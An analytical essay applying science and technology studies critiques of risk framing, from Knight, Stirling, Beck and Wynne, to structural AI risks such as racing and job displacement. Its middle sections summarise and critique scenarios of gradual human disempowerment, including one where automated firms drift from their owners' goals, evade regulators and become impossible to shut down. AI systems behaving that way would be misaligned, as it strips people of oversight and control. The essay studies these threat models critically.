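# Science and technology studies critiques of risk framing, applied to structural AI risk

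## Risk, framing and the terms of the dispute

Structural AI risk is harm from artificial intelligence that researchers trace to incentives, competition or institutions. It can arise even when every system works as its makers intended and nobody sets out to do damage. The two most important cases here are race dynamics, in which competition between firms or states rewards speed over caution, and displacement, the replacement of human workers by AI systems. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and how these and society shape each other. Since the 1980s, STS scholars have argued that officials who treat a public question about technology as a question of risk have already decided which questions count. They developed this argument by studying subjects such as nuclear power, toxic chemicals and genetically modified crops. Whether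 it also applies to AI is disputed, and the answer depends largely on what one means by "risk".

### What a risk number contains

In the narrow sense, risk is the probability of a defined harm combined with its severity, in the simplest version by multiplying the two. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a gas leak that would kill 50 people, and another plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a machine accident that would kill one worker. The gas and the machine are the hazards, the potential sources of harm from which an assessment starts. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 50, or 0.005 deaths a year, at the first plant and 0.01 × 1, or 0.01 deaths a year, at the second. On these figures, an inspector with time for one visit should go to the second plant, though most people would probably send her to the first. Much of the method's appeal is that it corrects for the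 tendency to focus on dramatic hazards.

The product of probability and consequences stays the same whatever one learns about the people. The 50 may live beside the first plant because they can afford nothing else, and there may be little need for what either plant makes. The inspector may care about such things, but the calculation leaves them out, so she has to consider them separately. *Public perceptions of transgenic products* (Marris, 2001) reviewed two decades of psychological research on what people mean by risk. In that research, experts tended to consider only probability and consequences, often counting only deaths as consequences, while lay people had further dimensions in mind.

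Both calculations took the probabilities as given. The American economist Frank Knight asked when that is justified. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) kept the word "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. An insurer of ten thousand houses can estimate how many will burn this year, but not which ones. Knight wrote that measurable risk of this kind is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He reserved "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that there is no group of similar cases to count.

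Knight did not treat the distinction between risk and uncertainty as absolute. He observed that people facing a single decision still express their estimates as odds and act on them, and that even true uncertainties show some regularity when grouped. On his account, a probability for a unique event is meaningful as an expression of opinion, and its worth depends on the judgement of whoever holds it.

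Two more terms, ambiguity and ignorance, come from the science policy researcher Andy Stirling. Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* starts from the two things a risk calculation needs, a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. If the list is sound but the probabilities are unreliable, the condition is Knight's uncertainty. Ambiguity arises when people disagree about the list itself, because they differ over what counts as a benefit or a harm, or over which alternatives to compare. Better data on probabilities will not settle that disagreement. Ignorance means that the list omits outcomes nobody has thought of. Stirling's example is the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Experts had thought them inert and benign, so no early assessment gave any probability for that damage.

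Stirling also describes a case in which estimates existed but were badly wrong. In models that nuclear regulators used for years, a given reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in 1,000,000 years. Counting the meltdown at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, Stirling puts the actual record at worse than one in 4,000 reactor-years. With about 400 reactors in the world, that is one such release every ten years, compared with one every 2,500 years or more under the models. The count is debatable because a single tsunami led to all three Fukushima meltdowns. Treating them as one accident would halve the actual rate, but it would still be more than a hundred times the modelled rate.

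In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison. Many of the studies gave tiny error ranges or none, yet results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. He still thinks risk methods suit road and airline safety statistics, consumer products in normal use and the epidemiology of familiar diseases. He objects when experts and officials also apply them to conditions of uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance.

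### How risk became the official language

Such methods became central to American government during disputes over chemicals. In the 1970s scientists were finding evidence that various substances might cause cancer, campaigners pressed for strict regulation, and the federal government set up new programmes in response. The evidence was clear for a few substances, such as asbestos, but thin and indirect for many more. Agencies needed a defensible way to decide, so they developed procedures for estimating how much harm a substance would do. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it first used its quantitative procedures on a large number of carcinogens in 1980, when it issued water quality criteria for 64 contaminants.

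Scientists, industry representatives and public-interest groups attacked the procedures, and Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the analysis of risk from the making of regulations. The National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, published the study as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The Red Book distinguished risk assessment, in which experts use the available facts to define the health effects of a hazard, from risk management, in which officials weigh policy alternatives and consider engineering data and social, economic and political concerns.

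Under this scheme, assessors work through up to four steps. They ask whether a chemical causes a given illness (hazard identification), how the probability of illness rises with the dose (dose-response assessment), how much of the chemical people take in (exposure assessment), and what the overall risk is and how uncertain it is (risk characterisation). The result is something like the figures for the two imaginary plants.

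The committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction but advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. It also acknowledged that policy could enter into assessment where the evidence ran out, for example in reasoning from high doses to low ones, because assessors then had to choose among possible inferences. Among the causes of the controversy, it listed the fact that the costs and benefits of regulation fall unequally on different groups. But the distinction encouraged a sequence in which experts establish how dangerous the chemical is, and officials then consider fairness, cost and politics. Whether anyone needs the chemical in the first place is not part of any of the four steps, and the committee's brief excluded "the broad social policy questions that have been raised".

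In 1996 a second committee of the same Council returned to risk characterisation, the last of the four steps. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* called the prevailing view of this step, as a summary of finished science, "seriously deficient". It argued that besides getting the science right, one also had to get the right science, meaning research on the issues that bear on the decision.

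One of the committee's examples was dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1994 the EPA completed a $6 million reassessment of its health risks, with a 2,000-page main document and a 96-page characterisation that tried to synthesise an estimated $1 billion of research. The scientific dispute continued, but the committee doubted that ending it would have helped much. Officials wanted the answer for decisions about incinerators, permits and contaminated sites. In those decisions, dioxin is one chemical among many and cancer is one harm among several, and residents may care most about why a neighbourhood that already has many toxic sites should get another.

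The proposed burial site for high-level nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. Government scientists had spent years studying the risk of leaks. Opponents cared about fairness: the region had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nation's nuclear test site. The committee added that nobody had made a convincing case that a permanent repository was needed yet, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission judged surface storage acceptably safe well into the next century.

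As a remedy, the National Academies committee proposed an "analytic-deliberative process", in which affected people take part from the time experts are formulating the problem, and analysis and discussion continue together until the end. It pointed to work on the Florida Everglades, where more than 100 scientists began by asking what condition they wanted the ecosystem to be in and came up with policy options that nobody had considered. Since the participants, as the committee describes them, were natural and social scientists, the gain seems to have come more from changing the question than from changing who took part. The committee did not want this much effort for every decision. It noted that the public had mostly trusted the authorities on aircraft, cars, food and drugs, and it judged the contested decisions to be few, though usually important.

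### What a frame settles

STS scholars would say that framing was the central issue in the dioxin and Yucca Mountain disputes. Framing is the choice of what a problem is about, and it determines which evidence and remedies are relevant. If a town council decides that the problem with a busy road outside a school is delay, it will count cars and may widen the road. If it decides that the problem is that children cannot walk to school alone, it will talk to parents and may well narrow the road. The council could have all its facts right in either case. As part of a wider criticism of predictive methods, Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, gives the regulatory example of officials who test chemicals one at a time and so cannot learn what happens to people exposed to several at once.

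STS researchers are well placed to notice such choices because they study scientists as people who work in institutions and share beliefs. Marris did this at a workshop on genetically engineered crops in 2000. Speakers tended to open or close by saying how their work would benefit society. Most often, they said the world must grow more food for a rising population. They did not examine whether people go hungry because there is too little food or because poverty and politics keep them from getting the food that exists, though the answer would affect which crops the laboratories should work on.

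Marris concludes from the wider field that scientific facts are "socially constructed", and notes that this often shocks scientists. The argument about framing does not depend on so strong a claim. One can hold that the relation between dioxin and cancer is the same whoever measures it, and still think that somebody chose to measure that relation and not others.

### The question for AI

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, such as faking a video for political ends, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. They proposed a structural perspective alongside these, for harm that arises because AI changes the incentives people face, or because existing incentives push developers to take risks. In such cases, which include racing and displacement, changing one person's conduct would do little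 to reduce the danger.

This widens the frame to include causes far removed from the final harm, but it keeps the word "risk". An analyst who models displacement as a hazard can estimate how many workers will lose their jobs and how likely that is. Whether employers should be free to make the change without asking the workers is a different sort of question. The framing critique is the claim that treating racing or displacement as a hazard narrows which questions count as legitimate. This claim has at least three versions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

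The weakest version of the critique is that when an issue is described as a risk, some questions about purpose, ownership or control drop out of the analysis. Anyone can check this by reading the analysis. In East Liverpool, Ohio, opponents of a hazardous-waste incinerator worried that approving it would encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste. They also worried that if officials postponed the definitive risk analysis until after test burns, the owners would already have put so much money into the plant that no government could refuse it. According to the 1996 committee, the risk assessments addressed neither concern. But every analysis omits something, and an omission is a fault only if the missing question matters to the decision and officials will not hear it at another stage. A defender of the Red Book would reply that officials hear such questions during risk management.

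A stronger, causal version of the claim is that when officials and experts speak of risk, they cause other people to stop asking the omitted questions, or to get no hearing when they do. Jasanoff makes such a claim when she writes that expert frameworks put up barriers against legitimate positions that do not fit their terms. The 1996 committee was more tentative and wrote only that intense attention to dioxin and cancer "may" draw attention away from other concerns. East Liverpool is awkward evidence for the causal version because the opponents kept asking even though the assessors did not answer them. The project stayed controversial for over a decade, and some neighbours came to distrust the whole assessment process.

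California's experience is even harder to reconcile with the claim that framing an issue as risk narrows debate. In 1992 the state began a project to rank environmental risks and involved a wide range of citizens. At the participants' request, it created a committee on environmental justice, whose members questioned whether ranking risks was a sound strategy at all. The exercise opened up a broader debate about the goals of environmental policy, though perhaps only because the organisers had included so many people. Case histories cannot establish that risk framing itself narrows debate, because they cannot show what people would have asked if officials had described the issue differently.

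The remaining version of the critique is that the framing serves someone's interest. Stirling holds a moderate form of it. He argues that interested parties have strong incentives to pick assumptions that produce the number they want, and that simple numbers help those who favour business as usual, sometimes without anybody intending it. However, showing that someone gains from a frame does not show that the gain explains the frame. Stirling also recounts an episode that does not fit the expectation that companies prefer simple answers. In 1999 the consumer-goods company Unilever paid him and his colleagues to map how leading science advisers' views of genetically modified crops varied with the way each adviser framed the options. A series of civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", though the minister concerned, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. This is one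 participant's recollection, but in it the civil servants wanted a simpler answer than the one the company had paid for. To apply this version of the critique to racing or displacement, a critic would need to name a beneficiary and give some evidence that the beneficiary helped to choose the frame.

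## The case for calling race dynamics and job displacement risks

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed their structural perspective, AI analysts already used the word "risk" for accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before a harm, when a system fails or a person abuses it. The usual remedies also apply at that step: more reliable software, ethical guidelines for engineers, and punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain of causes was often much longer and governments could intervene earlier in it.

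### Beyond accidents and misuse

Their historical illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account of the war's origins, the timetables interlocked so closely that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Governments with mainly defensive aims therefore had little time to find out what their neighbours intended. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case is more useful as an illustration of a structural cause than as evidence that such causes are common.

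Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by being able to strike back after suffering one, which is why it hides some of its missiles in submarines. Better AI analysis of sensor data could let a rival track those missiles and destroy them first. A government that fears this has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The war that followed might involve no AI system at all, let alone a faulty or misused one. They leave open how plausible this is.

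Job displacement belongs in the same category as the nuclear case because AI changes the situation people face in both. If AI makes spending on machines more profitable than spending on wages, employers will cut jobs even though every system does what its buyer wanted.

Existing institutions also influence AI, and racing between competitors is one way this happens. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash. Commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that a car which braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but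 they would have worked under the same pressure.

Legislatures and courts can relieve such pressure within a country with rules that bind every company, but nobody has that authority over states. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed, a policy that leaves the decision partly to those adversaries.

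The Uber case also shows that the categories overlap, since most people would call it an accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), which Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, handles this overlap by treating structure as a perspective on any danger. On this view, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given danger and how much changing them would help compared with other measures, but it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural. Some cases still involve neither malice nor incompetence. For example, capable, well-meaning companies and armies might gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind.

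In a later comment under the post, one of its authors doubted that anybody needs the abstraction. They suggested that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture, and that keeping all of these in mind may be enough. Another commenter objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, since the engineers had probably realised that they were making the car less safe. This objection is also a problem for the structural view. The law calls knowingly risking other people's safety recklessness, and explaining such behaviour by incentives can make reckless people look like victims of their circumstances.

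### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Removing a reckless engineer will do little if the next one faces the same incentives. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, illustrates this pattern with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone.

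Critch applies this to the economy in a story he calls the Production Web. Companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They also sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

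Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate themselves rather than fall behind. The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production, whoever supplies it. He counts the race among AI companies to lower their safety standards as another process of this kind, and other researchers have modelled that race formally.

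Several stories by one writer will agree if he builds the same competitive pressure into each, so the agreement among Critch's stories is not evidence that real competition is so hard to divert. Critch cites policy research which found that industries have sometimes raced to the top or the middle on safety. He also assumes that the automated companies' objectives drift away from what their owners want. A company that stayed loyal to its shareholders could presumably compete just as hard. If such companies prospered, people who own shares would keep some influence over the economy, but people who depend on wages would still lose theirs.

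### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed argument of this type starts from that loss. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) first ask why large institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other is that the institutions need people's work and cooperation to function. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

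Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US GDP, and wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do something more complex. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually be better at the complex work too, leaving people no other work to move into.

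Companies would then have strong reasons to switch to AI. Those that insisted on human oversight would be slower than their rivals. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, but it has to train each new employee, and employment is subject to taxes and safety rules that mostly don't yet apply to software. Expecting automation would also make people invest less in human skills, because neither students nor employers want to pay for skills that may soon be worthless. Good wages in the meantime would offer little reassurance, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

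They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food. To see how the relative kind could go unnoticed, imagine an economy of 100 units in which households spend 70. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and household spending doubles to 140, households can buy twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 70 per cent to 14, so producers have far less reason to care what they want.

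Culture's dependence on people is less obvious. Ideas and customs have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems could weaken this limit once they write, recommend and consume much of what circulates. People would have understandable reasons to go along with the change, since an AI companion never runs out of patience and software can produce songs and stories cheaply and to personal taste.

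Kulveit and colleagues' early example of culture that no longer depends on people is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and developers trained later models on data that included these texts. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. The example is also weak, because people found Sydney fascinating and did most of the spreading themselves.

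States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who apply the law with some discretion. A government that taxed the profits of automated companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or to listen to them. With automated police and surveillance, it would not have to worry about officers refusing orders, and it could stop a revolt before it started. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complex for anyone to understand without help. Elections could continue, but they would have less and less influence on what the government does.

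The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, whose revenue comes largely from oil or similar sources. Their governments need little tax from citizens, so they can rule with less regard for them and buy the loyalty of important groups. But there are exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter.

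Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that a loss of human influence over the economy, culture or the state would speed up losses in the other two, rather than being corrected by them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, much as the tobacco industry did for decades. Attempts to fix the problem in one area can also move it to another. If a state taxes automated companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state depends less on them. If the state also protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it decides what they may say and read. Giving voters more power over the state would help only as long as AI-driven culture had not distorted what they wanted.

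Humanity may lose control without anyone deciding that it should. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals, so this can happen as local decisions to delegate accumulate, many of them rational.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the driving force and leave out most of what sociologists know about conflict. People organise, resist and change their minds, and any of this could slow or reverse the process. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička compares a new technology to an open door that somebody still has to decide to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that under competition, whoever stays outside loses ground to those who go in. That is a good answer for a single company but a much weaker one against a law that binds all the competitors,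 and Kulveit and colleagues accept that such laws, backed by international agreement, could help. The dispute is therefore about whether people can coordinate while they still have the leverage to do so. History gives examples of both success and failure, and the scenario alone doesn't show which of them AI will resemble.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kulveit and his co-authors describe disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, a term that usually suggests something more sudden. An existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, observes that researchers have mostly imagined such an outcome as a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a carelessly specified goal. The philosopher Toby Ord even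 made decisiveness part of the meaning of "existential catastrophe".

The accumulative hypothesis, by contrast, holds that many smaller disruptions weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are minor individually but significant in total. The two hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts (one superintelligent system or many ordinary ones), how it spreads (everywhere at once or through particular sectors), and how it develops (at a runaway pace or by slow erosion).

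Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes have kept basic income schemes too small to compensate. Propaganda and surveillance have destroyed much of the public's trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the attack, but in this one markets crash, people riot, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

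In *Gradual Disempowerment*, job displacement removes institutions' reason to serve people, though the resulting society could be orderly and rich. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, displacement makes society fragile, and a plain case of misuse then triggers the catastrophe. One attraction of her argument is that it gives structural researchers and security experts a reason to work together. It also removes the sharp line between existential risks and the "social" risks, such as discrimination and unemployment, that other researchers study.

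Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but economies recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. Jedlička's objection applies here too, though he overstates it when he writes that the feedback in her scenario only makes things worse. Her diagram allows for temporary recoveries, and citizens in her account resist surveillance, although their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely. Kasirzadeh says there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and she proposes computer simulations to substantiate it. Until such work succeeds, her scenario shows how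 a collapse could happen but not how likely it is.

### Reasons for using the word

One could describe all these processes as injustices or bad policy. One reason to call them risks instead is that this puts diffuse harms on the same list as more familiar dangers. A minister who hears that AI may change the labour market will probably send the matter to the employment department. If she hears that this change is a catastrophic risk, she may discuss it alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

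Race dynamics and job displacement are easier to list as risks than to rank against other risks. Kasirzadeh points out that people use "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its consequences. Only the last, which we used to rank the two imaginary plants, allows a direct comparison across dangers, and nobody has such a figure for racing or displacement. She uses the word in its causal sense for her own scenario, and says that accumulative risks are harder to model than decisive ones. If structure is a perspective and not a category, a table with separate rows for accidents and structural risks will also count the Uber crash twice.

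Some of the missing measurements may be obtainable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. But interpreting these figures would take some care. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, separates deference from disempowerment, because a person who defers to good advice may lose nothing by it. Any assessment of lost influence also involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, whereas a climate scientist can measure carbon dioxide without first making such a judgement.

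Speaking of risk also allows people to act before anyone has proved harm, which matters if the harm could be permanent. If a government requires human officials to decide tax appeals and the fear behind the rule turns out to be groundless, it can repeal the rule. If it automates the appeals and the fear turns out to be right, there may be no officials left who know how to do the work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that people might not detect a gradual loss of control until they had given up their authority, which would make waiting for proof a poor strategy.

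I find this the strongest of the reasons, but it justifies less than it may seem to.

Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from earlier diagnosis and can't get that time back. A badly chosen precaution could even make things worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries restrict AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. The case for early action is strongest for permanent losses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, a standard most job losses would not meet.

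Early action also doesn't always require the language of risk. A legislature can give workers a right to a say in automation because it thinks they are entitled to one, without estimating what will happen if they lack it.

The remaining reason is that governments already have laws, agencies and procedures for dealing with risks. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a risk management framework for AI. A researcher who wants officials to act on race dynamics has an incentive to use terms those officials already use.

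Many of these tools for managing risk, however, deal with one firm or activity at a time. Kasirzadeh describes a model in which regulators score firms or activities and inspect the high scorers more often, and another in which companies organise themselves to manage their own risks. A company could do well under both while its speed pushed every competitor to cut corners. Racing and displacement need something closer to financial regulation, where officials watch for dangers that build up across many banks at once, and Kasirzadeh recommends a network of oversight bodies on that pattern. For racing between states, Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to treaties, and cite the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as proof that rivals can cooperate. They add that such agreements require a shared definition of the problem, limits that everyone accepts, technical means of monitoring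 them and credible punishment for those who break them. Governments would still have to create most of that for AI, whatever they call the problem.

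## Beck: risk as a product of modern institutions

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck doubted that existing institutions could manage dangers of this kind, because he thought those institutions had helped produce them. His book *Risikogesellschaft* came out in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, and sold some 60,000 copies in five years. The English translation is *Risk Society* (Beck, 1992). Beck says in the preface that he was trying to discern a future that had only begun to take shape, and was not doing empirical research. His claims are therefore better read as hypotheses than as findings, and some have held up better than others.

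### Dangers that come from success

The book's opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (Beck, 1986), begins with a change in what people fight over. While poverty was widespread, political conflict was mainly about who got the wealth that industry produced, and most people accepted some pollution in return for having more. By the 1970s most West Germans were free of severe need, and industry had grown so much that its by-products were damaging forests, water and food. Beck expected conflicts over who bears such harms to add to the older conflicts over wealth rather than replace them.

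The dangers Beck has in mind come from too much industry, and people usually can't perceive them. A woman nursing her baby in a Munich suburb can't taste the pesticide residues in her milk. She learns of them only if a laboratory tests for them, and then she has to rely on experts to tell her whether the amount matters. Earlier dangers were easier to perceive. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century are said to have choked on the fumes before they could drown. Anyone could smell the river, and the remedy was better sanitation.

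These dangers also cross borders. Norway and Sweden had little heavily polluting industry, but pollution from other countries was killing their trees. The dangers strain insurance too, which works best when an accident ends and insurers can add up the losses. A reactor accident may harm people born decades later. Beck writes that nuclear plants are not privately insurable, which is too strong, since insurers do cover them up to a limit, but his point holds for the worst accidents, where losses would far exceed that limit. In a lecture, *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006), he added that compensation makes no sense for irreversible changes, such as a permanently altered climate.

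Beck uses the word "risk" for all of this, much more loosely than Knight or the Red Book does. In the lecture he defines it as the anticipation of catastrophe. A danger can be a risk in this sense because people expect it and argue about it, whatever its probability.

### Twenty factories and no culprit

Beck notes that smoke usually comes from many chimneys and contributes to illnesses that have other possible causes. Suppose that 100 children in a valley fall ill each year with a choking cough. Twenty identical factories open, and the number rises to 150. If nothing else has changed, the smoke makes 50 children ill every year, but doctors cannot tell which 50 because the cough is the same either way. For any one sick child, the chance that smoke was the cause is one in three, and the chance that a particular factory's smoke was the cause is about one in sixty. A court that requires each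 family to show that a particular factory probably caused the illness will reject all 150 claims. Each rejection is reasonable by that standard, but together they mean that the factories pay nothing for the 50 illnesses.

According to Beck, judges in Japan instead accepted a statistical correlation between pollution levels and a disease as proof of cause, and ordered firms that had emitted the pollutant to pay large sums. In the valley, with the same air and the same medical evidence, a court using this rule could make the factories compensate all 150 families, although 100 of the children would have fallen ill anyway. Or it could award each family a third of its losses, so that the factories would pay for roughly as much illness as they cause.

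Beck uses the term "relations of definition" for the rules that determine who must prove harm, to whom and by what standard. He modelled the phrase on Marx's "relations of production". For Marx, factory owners had power over people who had only their labour to sell. Beck thinks that people who can influence the rules of proof have a similar power over those exposed to a danger, since they can keep it officially classed as small while the exposure continues.

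German parents confronted these rules in the 1980s when their children had attacks of pseudo-croup, a swelling of the airway that causes coughing and difficulty breathing. Studies had found pseudo-croup surprisingly often when sulphur dioxide briefly reached 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. German law allowed twice that concentration, four times what the World Health Organization considered acceptable. The parents also found that official readings stayed within the limit because officials averaged smoky districts with wooded ones. Beck mocks a similar use of averages in an expert report on lead by comparing it to saying that two men ate an average of one apple each when one of them ate both.

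Beck accuses the scientists in these disputes of multiplying dangers by insisting on strict proof. He has a good reason to want a lower standard, because the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful. A scientist who sets a limit too high may lose some reputation, while the people exposed may get cancer. But strict standards also protect people from false accusations, and a court that accepted every correlation would sometimes punish firms for coincidences. The correlation in the valley is convincing only because the example assumes that nothing else changed.

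### Organised irresponsibility

Responsibility can also disappear outside the courts. In Beck's example of contaminated farmland, farmers who spread too much fertiliser can say that European farm policy leaves them no choice. The chemical companies have licences for their products, the officials who granted the licences had scientific support, and the scientists do not farm the land. All these excuses are at least partly true. Limits on individual substances allow a similar defence. Beck imagines a gang of poisoners who tell the judge that each of them kept below the permitted dose.

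Beck later called this pattern organised irresponsibility. He developed the idea in an argument with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, as he explains in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*. Luhmann described modern society as a set of separate systems, each of which can deal with problems only in its own terms, such as prices for the economy, guilt for the law and truth for science. Beck accepted much of this description but thought it amounted to an indictment. Officials, companies and scientists can all do their jobs properly and still jointly produce a danger that none of them has to answer for. An ordinary division of labour is enough to cause this, even though the name suggests a plot.

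Beck also applied the term to global finance, where competition is so strong that no participant can change where money flows. This resembles the processes Critch describes, which continue no matter who takes part, and it too can give individuals an excuse. Beck saw this danger, and in the 1986 chapter he complains that people who blame "the system" can go on doing harm as if they were personally absent.

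### How risk becomes political

Beck did not think people were helpless. He calls disputes over risk an unwanted means of democratisation, because they open decisions in industry and science to public argument without anyone intending it. For example, while foresters blamed bark beetles or poor management for dying trees, the matter stayed local. Once the public recognised industrial pollution as the cause, car makers and power companies had to defend themselves, and outsiders began to discuss what equipment a private company should install, which owners and engineers had previously settled among themselves.

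He adds that this effect does not depend on whether the scientific claim is right. A company can also lose customers over a false alarm, so the mechanism Beck welcomes can unfairly harm companies.

On this view, people start asking about purpose and control once they see that they are at risk, which is nearly the opposite of the effect proposed in the causal version of the framing critique. Yet Beck also writes that dealing with modern dangers "in the normal terms of risk" is an effective way of legitimising them. The two statements are compatible because the first is about people recognising a danger and looking for those responsible, which starts debate, while the second is about experts calculating a probability and declaring it acceptable, which tends to end it.

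Brian Wynne, a British STS scholar, did not think the second activity opened the argument as far as Beck hoped. In *Risk and environment as legitimatory discourses of technology* (Wynne, 2002), he observed that even critics who stress the uncertainties in a risk assessment usually assume that more science will resolve them, and so do not challenge the promise that scientists will eventually be able to predict and control what they make. Wynne also thought that campaigns to make risk assessment more transparent and inclusive drew attention away from the earlier stage at which researchers and their funders choose which technologies to develop. For example, citizens who win a seat on the committee that sets pesticide limits may still have no say in whether public laboratories should work on pesticides or on ways to farm without them. An argument about risk can then protect the people who direct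 innovation, even if no one intends it to.

Beck's example of the forests partly supports both him and Wynne. The dispute did bring the equipment of power plants into public debate. But one of the remedies Beck mentions is to fit coal-fired plants with better scrubbers, which would clean the smoke without changing the choice to burn coal. Whether a dispute goes further probably depends on who takes part and what they want, and Wynne's general argument cannot settle that for a particular case.

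### Beck's public and the question of class

Wynne had an earlier disagreement with Beck about where public criticism comes from. Beck wrote that without scientific arguments such criticism remains dull, and critics cannot even perceive most of what they are criticizing. This portrays the public as rather passive, trusting the authorities until experts begin to contradict one another. In their introduction to the English edition of *Risk Society*, Wynne and the sociologist Scott Lash pointed out that people who do not protest may never have accepted a technology. They may feel dependent on the institutions in charge and powerless over them, as Wynne's interviews with sheep farmers near a nuclear site suggested.

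The parents in Beck's book distrusted the official limits because their children were choking, and they did not wait for scientists to disagree. However, officials and scientists gave the parents' experience no weight on its own, so the parents had to collect data. The case seems to support both Wynne's account of how doubt begins and Beck's account of what doubters need to get a hearing. For AI, this is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which few workers object to new software, since some may be resigned to it.

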